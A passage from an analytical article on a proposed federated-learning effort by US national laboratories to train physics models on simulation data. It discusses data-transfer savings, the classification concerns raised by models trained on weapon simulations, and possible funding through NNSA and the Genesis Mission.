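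Reducing traffic is also a better reason to use federated learning when the data comes from simulations. If a simulation has a billion cells and stores five 8-byte numbers for each, one snapshot takes up 40 GB. An eight-round run with the largest Llama would transfer about 6.8 TB in all, the size of 170 such snapshots, and a single simulation can produce more than that. For large simulation archives, exchanging weights could therefore move much less data than copying the results to one place.

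Classification may be harder to manage, however. A language model trained on weapons reports is a risk mainly if it repeats or pieces together what the reports contain. A physics model trained on weapon simulations would be sensitive even if it had memorized nothing, because it would be built to predict how the parts of a weapon behave, and anyone with the weights could use it to test designs. The laboratories could avoid this by starting with unclassified physics, but Carlson does not say which equations or simulations the team will use.

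The choice of physics also affects who can fund the work. NNSA's AI money could support models of warhead materials or high explosives, but probably not a model intended only for civilian energy research. The Genesis Mission has other sources of funding. The Department of Energy requested $1.2 billion for 2027 for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, partly to support the mission. *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, July 2026) reported that the two laboratories would lead 13 of the programme's projects, in fields that include fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. Fusion and nuclear fuel research rely heavily on simulations of this kind, so the federated physics models could belong to one of those projects. Carlson's slides do not identify the project or indicate whether Los Alamos and Livermore are taking part.
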